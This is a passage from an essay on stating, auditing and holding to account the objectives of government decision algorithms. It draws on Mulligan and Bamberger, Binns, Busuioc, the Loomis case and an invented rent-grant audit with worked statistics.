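| UK standard | The published record | Purpose, use and data | Nothing beyond the public record |
| US memorandum | Assessment of purpose and benefits | Yearly inventory | A chance to appeal, where appropriate |

Only the French rules give the affected person the system's weights, and only the EU's technical file has to specify what the system optimizes.

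### A stated purpose and a real trade-off

Most register entries describe a purpose. Suppose an entry lists a benefits tool's aim as reducing fraud and error while treating claimants fairly. Officials are considering lowering the score at which the tool flags a claim. They expect the lower threshold to flag another 100 claims, of which 20 will contain serious errors and 80 will be correct. Those 80 claimants will wait longer for their money.

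The entry cannot settle the question, because the change would reduce error but also delay payments to honest claimants. If the agency had added one sentence to the entry setting a limit of three delayed honest claimants for each serious error found, the answer would be no, since the new threshold delays four. A claimants' group could then argue for a limit of two, or ask the agency to pay people while it investigates.

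### Buying a system as making policy

A department that buys a tool off the shelf may not know enough to state its objective. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that American agencies make policy when they buy machine-learning systems, without the public process that policy usually requires. Procurement rules are meant to secure a good price and fair competition, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the contract.

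Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman used public-records requests to ask 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programmes. Only Allegheny County provided its algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most of the public bodies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or how to measure its success, so an auditor there would have had no stated objective to test the model against.

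A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis after considering his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Loomis objected that the tool took gender into account. The state replied that the tool compared each offender with others of the same gender. The case reached Wisconsin's highest court, but no court could establish how the software used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that officials had discussed the question when they bought the software. The highest court allowed judges to use the scores but required warnings, including one that nobody had completed a validation study on the state's own population.

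A seemingly technical choice can also set policy for a group that nobody had in mind. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery shops from accepting food stamps after its software found patterns it associated with fraud, such as large purchases minutes apart and payments in whole dollars. The shops mainly served Muslim families from East Africa. A reporter found innocent explanations. Women often shopped together, families without cars bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat, and customers ordered meat by the dollar rather than by weight. The department used one model of suspicious behaviour for every shop, which in effect made unusual but lawful shopping habits a reason for exclusion.

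Mulligan and Bamberger's remedy is to apply the "arbitrary and capricious" standard from American administrative law to some of an agency's design choices. Courts can overturn an agency's decision under this standard if, for example, the agency gave no adequate reasons or ignored a factor that Congress told it to consider. The standard would cover design choices that limit officials' future discretion or involve a choice between values. An agency would have to get technical advice, record its reasons, and let the public see and influence the political choices. In the food-stamp case, shopkeepers could have told the agency about the goats, and the agency would have had to defend its list of suspicious patterns.

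They also recommend "contestable design", in which software shows staff the value judgements built into it and lets them intervene. A hearing before the purchase is not enough for a model that keeps learning, because its policy can change while it is in use.

Mulligan and Bamberger's proposal would slow down purchases, though agencies would not need to hold hearings for simple tools such as spreadsheets. A bigger problem is that agencies may lack expertise. The proposal called for central teams such as the federal government's 18F to advise them, but the government closed 18F in 2025. Courts would review only whether an agency had considered the right factors and explained its decision, and would not judge tradeoffs such as whether one undetected fraud is as bad as four delayed payments.

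Officials in a hurry can also change a system before inviting comments, as the US transplant network did in 2025 with its published weights for allocating lungs.

### Reasons that other people could accept

The computer scientist Reuben Binns argued in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) that a body that uses an algorithm should be able to justify the algorithm's design and operation to the people it affects. The justification should rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, even though they have different moral and religious beliefs. Binns drew on the idea in political philosophy that people who hold power over others should justify its use in this way.

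Binns's test concerns the reasons for a choice, while Mulligan and Bamberger mainly want to reform the procedure. Suppose a city holds hearings, publishes its evidence and decides to count a married couple's housing need at twice that of an unmarried couple, because most councillors believe that God disapproves of cohabitation. The city has explained itself in public, but its reason depends on a religious belief that many reasonable residents reject. A supplier might give extra weight to children without asking anyone, for a reason that almost everyone could accept. The supplier's choice could pass Binns's test but would still fail Mulligan and Bamberger's.

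Public reason rules out some weights but seldom leaves only one. People with good reasons can disagree about whether a child should count for 10 points or 15. An agency therefore also needs a fair procedure for choosing among the weights it could justify.

### Auditing a stated objective

A stated objective is useful only if the system follows it. If the objective is a published formula that software applies without exceptions, an auditor can simply run a sample of cases through the formula and compare the results with the official ones. If the formula is secret, a machine-learning model produces the score, or officials can override the result, the auditor has to estimate the objective instead. The analysis of PROGRESA's ranking shows that an auditor can estimate the weights from decisions, given good evidence on who gains.

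Before looking at any decisions, the auditor writes down the weights, outcomes and constraints the agency stated, with the dates on which they applied. Otherwise the auditor may interpret a vague aim to fit the results. For example, the auditor might record that a city's rule for rent grants counts a gain to a household with a disabled member 1.5 times as much as the same gain to another household.

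The auditor collects applications and award decisions, estimates how much each household would gain from a grant, and finds the weights that best explain which households received one. In this invented case, the estimated weight on disabled households is about 1.1.

**Test the difference.** Weights are ratios, so it is convenient to work with logarithms:

z = (log of estimated weight − log of stated weight) / standard error

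The log of 1.5 is 0.405. If the log of the estimate is 0.10 and its standard error is 0.12, z is about −2.5. If the city were following its rule, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval for the weight, 0.87 to 1.40, excludes 1.5.

An auditor who tested the estimate against equal weights would have found no significant difference and might have reported that the city treated everyone alike, although that is not what the city had promised. The standard error must also account for uncertainty about households' gains, or the result will look more precise than it is.

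**Look for the cause.** The auditor can repeat the estimate for several rankings, changing one thing at a time.

| Ranking | Implied weight on disabled households |
|---|---|
| Stated formula with corrected data | 1.50 |
| Stated formula with the city's data | 1.25 |
| The software's own ranking | 1.25 |
| Final awards | 1.10 |

The first row is a check on the method. If its value were not roughly 1.5, the auditor would have to fix the estimate before criticizing the city. The drop to 1.25 in the second row comes from the data, perhaps because the city's records leave out many people's disabilities. The software adds no further error, so its design matches the formula. The last drop comes from officials overriding the software's ranking when they made the awards.

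Each cause needs a different response. The city can correct its records and repair faulty software, but it should ask officials why they overrode the ranking before it stops them from doing so. The officials may have known about urgent cases that the formula missed. If so, the city might do better to change the objective.

### What an audit needs and how it can mislead

The audit's result depends on how well the grant's effects have been measured. If disabled households gain 20 per cent more from a grant than the auditor assumes, their implied weight is 1.10 divided by 1.2, or about 0.92, which means the system slightly disfavours them rather than slightly favouring them. A city with no trial or other good evidence of the grant's effects can check whether its software follows the formula, but it should be cautious about claiming to know whose gains the formula gives more weight to.

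The auditor also needs close cases, in which the stated weight would lead to a different award than other weights would. When one household would gain far more than another, as in the earlier example of the rural and urban households, an award to that household is consistent with a wide range of weights.

A small audit may miss a serious departure. With a standard error of 0.30 instead of 0.12, the interval in the example would run from about 0.6 to 2.0, which includes both the promised weight and equal treatment, so the city could announce that it had passed. To reduce the standard error to 0.12, the auditor would need about six times as many similar decisions. Auditors should therefore publish the interval, so that readers can distinguish an agency that kept its promise from one whose audit was inconclusive.

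Large audits can produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 independent weights at the usual 5 per cent significance level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look wrong even if the agency has followed them all. The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the most important weights in advance or by using a stricter threshold.

Some rules do not fit a set of weights. A city might always house families with newborns first, however much others would gain. Fitting an additive model would produce a high weight on newborns, and the auditor might mistake a published constraint for hidden favouritism. The audit also covers only people in the records. If disabled residents do not apply because the form is hard to use, the city could fail them while following its weights perfectly.

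To test for discrimination, an auditor often needs to know people's ethnicity, health or religion, which European law treats as especially sensitive. The amended AI Act lets providers and deployers process such data to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards and cannot pass them to other parties. This makes it easier for an agency to audit itself, but it does not help outside researchers check the agency's work. The new permission also does not require anyone to look for bias.

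### Who answers for the objective

An audit can find a gap without establishing who should answer for it. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, uses an established definition of accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum, such as a court or parliament. The forum needs information about that conduct before it hears the explanation. It can then ask questions and pass judgement, and a penalty or remedy must be possible.

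Busuioc argues that responsibility stays with people and organizations, including a system's suppliers and the public bodies that adopt it. When software advises an official, an accountability forum has to examine both how the system reached its recommendation and how the official used it. The source of the objective affects how much the forum is likely to learn.

| Source of the objective | Who chose the values | What they can explain | Who should answer |
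|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | The body that adopted it | Why it chose each weight | That body, and officials who departed from the weights |
| Inferred | Past officials, perhaps unknowingly, and whoever decided to reuse their values | How they estimated the weights and why they adopted them | The agency that adopted the estimate, and the analyst for errors in it |
| Absorbed from training data | Whoever picked the target variable, often a supplier | Perhaps only how they trained the model | The agency that uses the system, and the supplier |

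When an objective is stated, a forum can question the people who adopted it and compare their reasons with the results. Those people may still blame each other, especially if one body proposed the weights and another approved them. A clear goal can also make it easier to admit failure, as when Amsterdam stopped its welfare-fraud pilot after the model failed to meet the city's aims.

An agency that reuses an inferred objective has a weak defence if it says it is only continuing past practice, because it decided to apply the weights to new cases. The analyst should be accountable for errors in the estimate. If the estimate is good but the policy it describes is unjust, the elected council that adopts it should be accountable.

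When a system has learned its objective from data, accountability often fails at the first stage, which is finding out what the system does. In the Loomis case, the courts could not judge how the software used gender because they could not find out how it did so. The state was still responsible for using the scores, but holding it to account would have meant asking why it bought a tool it could not explain. An agency should have to answer that question even when nobody can prove that the tool's objective is bad.

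Under the EU's amended AI Act, an agency that builds a high-risk casework tool on a company's language model and puts it into service under its own name becomes the tool's provider. The agency and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the agency needs to comply, and regulators will be able to fine companies that break this rule. Through the agreement, the agency could learn how the supplier trained the model. But the supplier might not know which of two homeless families the model would put first, so the agency would have to test that itself.
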